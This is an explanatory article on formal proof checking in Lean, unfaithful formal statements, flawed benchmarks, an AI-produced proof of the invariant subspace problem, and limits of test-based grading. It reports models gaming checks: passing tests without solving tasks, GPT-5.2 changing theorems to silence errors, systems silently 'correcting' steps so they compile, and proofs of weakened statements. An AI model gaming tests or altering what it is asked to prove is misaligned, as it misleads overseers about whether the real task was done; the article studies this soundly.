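This holds if the errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. But real errors often follow a pattern, and models trained on tests sometimes learn to pass the tests without solving the task.

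### What a proof checker guarantees

A *proof assistant* is software for writing mathematics in a formal language that a computer can check. The best known is Lean, which comes with Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems. Checking a proof in Lean works as follows:

1. A person or model translates the claim into a formal statement.
2. A person or model writes a proof, also in Lean.
3. Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms.
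4. The kernel accepts the proof only if there are no gaps.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips many obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include all of them. This rules out the kind of omission in the earlier solution to |x − 2| = 3, where every step was true but one case was missing. If the formal statement covers every x, the proof must cover numbers below 2.

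*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the guarantee is narrow. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't certify that this statement matches the original claim, or that the original claim was the right one to prove. A developer also has to check which axioms the proof uses, because anyone can make a theorem trivial by adding it as an axiom. The software around the kernel can also have bugs. Before version 4.20.0, one of them could make Lean report success for a proof that the kernel hadn't checked.

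*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the translation problem with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1) attains its maximum. Lean accepts all three of these versions as well-formed statements, given here in words:

| Version | Meaning |
|---|---|
| If K is compact and not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | The intended theorem |
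| The same, without "not empty" | False, since an empty set contains no such x |
| If K is compact and not empty, every y in K has some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x) | Trivially true, because x can equal y |

No valid proof of the second version exists, so a model would unfairly lose credit for failing to prove it. The third has a very short proof, which the kernel would accept even though it proves nothing about maximums.

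In Lean, division by zero gives zero, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. A translator who overlooks these conventions can write a statement that looks right but means something else.

### How often formal statements are unfaithful

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means what the original meant. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how faithfully an agent translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent used GPT-5.2 and could search Mathlib and revise its work after reading Lean's error messages. Of the translations, 198 compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed. Two language-model judges rejected 67 of those. Three people then reviewed the rejections and confirmed 54 as real errors by majority, so at least 27% of the statements that compiled were unfaithful.

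One original statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even people who can read Lean may miss such an error or disagree about whether it counts.

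Error messages helped GPT-5.2 get many more translations right, but the model could also get rid of an error message by changing the theorem. Without any tools, it produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected nine. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same statements without tools, and 94% and 96% of their translations compiled, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but a review by two other AI systems attributed only four of the rejections to real translation errors. This result may be somewhat too favorable, because no one reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself, and both translating models may have seen the textbooks in training.

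As translators improve, a judge's rejections become less reliable. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but that share falls to 8% if only 1% of the statements are unfaithful.

Translating a proof into Lean is riskier when the proof is wrong. Experts found that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 of those 22, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out an operation on a matrix, and the system fixed it so that the step would compile. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this *silent correction*. It leads to false acceptance because Lean checks the corrected step instead of the student's, as happens when a rewriter changes 54 to 56 before grading.

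Published benchmarks contain unfaithful statements too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that they could prove mechanically, though this total counts some problems more than once because they appear in several versions. Half of the defects came from one benchmark's use of axioms.

These defects can lower or raise scores. Two models solved none of 20 unprovable statements, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) also notes that a model gets full credit for proving an oversimplified version of a problem. The AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 on a list of Paul Erdős's open problems this way, and the easy proof revealed that the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended.

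### The invariant subspace problem

In December 2026, Anthropic released a paper and a Lean proof by its model Claude that settle the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some closed subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. The written proof takes five pages (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*), and the Lean files run to 3,753 lines.

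Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from its source files in an independent audit, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Three separate proof checkers accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The auditors also had to confirm that the formal statement describes the right problem. Mathematicians found such operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. If the Lean statement had allowed any Banach space, the kernel would have accepted a proof of a known result. Go Check Yourself traced each term to its definition in Mathlib and found that the statement requires a Hilbert space.

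The auditors also checked the word "closed" by removing it from the statement. Claude's proof then no longer compiled, which is the correct outcome because the claim is false without that word. The auditors proved this in Lean too.

Two papers from 2023 had argued that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. Someone comparing them with Claude's paper would have had to decide which argument was more convincing. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof settles the conflict regardless of how well each paper is written.

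### The cost of tests and formal statements

Running tests takes little effort, but writing good ones takes skilled work. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, experts reviewed 1,699 problems to produce a set of 500, with three experts independently checking each problem. Some of the tests in that set still rejected correct fixes. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on flaws AI auditors had flagged in the original benchmark. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. A developer can reuse the tests for every new model, which spreads the work over many evaluations.

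Formal proofs are becoming faster to write. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) estimated that someone who knows Lean would need several months to write the proofs for one benchmark. In August 2026, Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, though people had expected the project to take years. The result has about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic, but no one has to read them all to trust it. A reader has to check the final statement, which for Fermat's theorem needs little more than whole numbers, addition and powers. The invariant subspace problem required more care because its statement depends on many more definitions.

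Language models can help screen formal statements, but people still have to sort through the false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six types of error in 92 problems, for a total of $6.86. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

### Qualities that still need a grader

Tests and proofs cover only part of what people want from an answer. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, gives documentation as an example of something a program can't easily score. A function can pass every test and still be so tangled that no one can safely change it. A proof can be valid but irrelevant to the user's question, or impossible to learn from. After Claude's result, the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a separate explanation of the construction for human readers.

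METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much these qualities matter in software. Four maintainers of SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models from 2024 and 2025. Some objections concerned faults the tests had missed, such as bugs or damage to other code, and others concerned style, wordiness or failure to follow the project's standards.

The maintainers are also an imperfect standard, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would.

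Surface cues can sway judgments of style and readability, as they can any other grading. METR limited one such cue by not telling the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.
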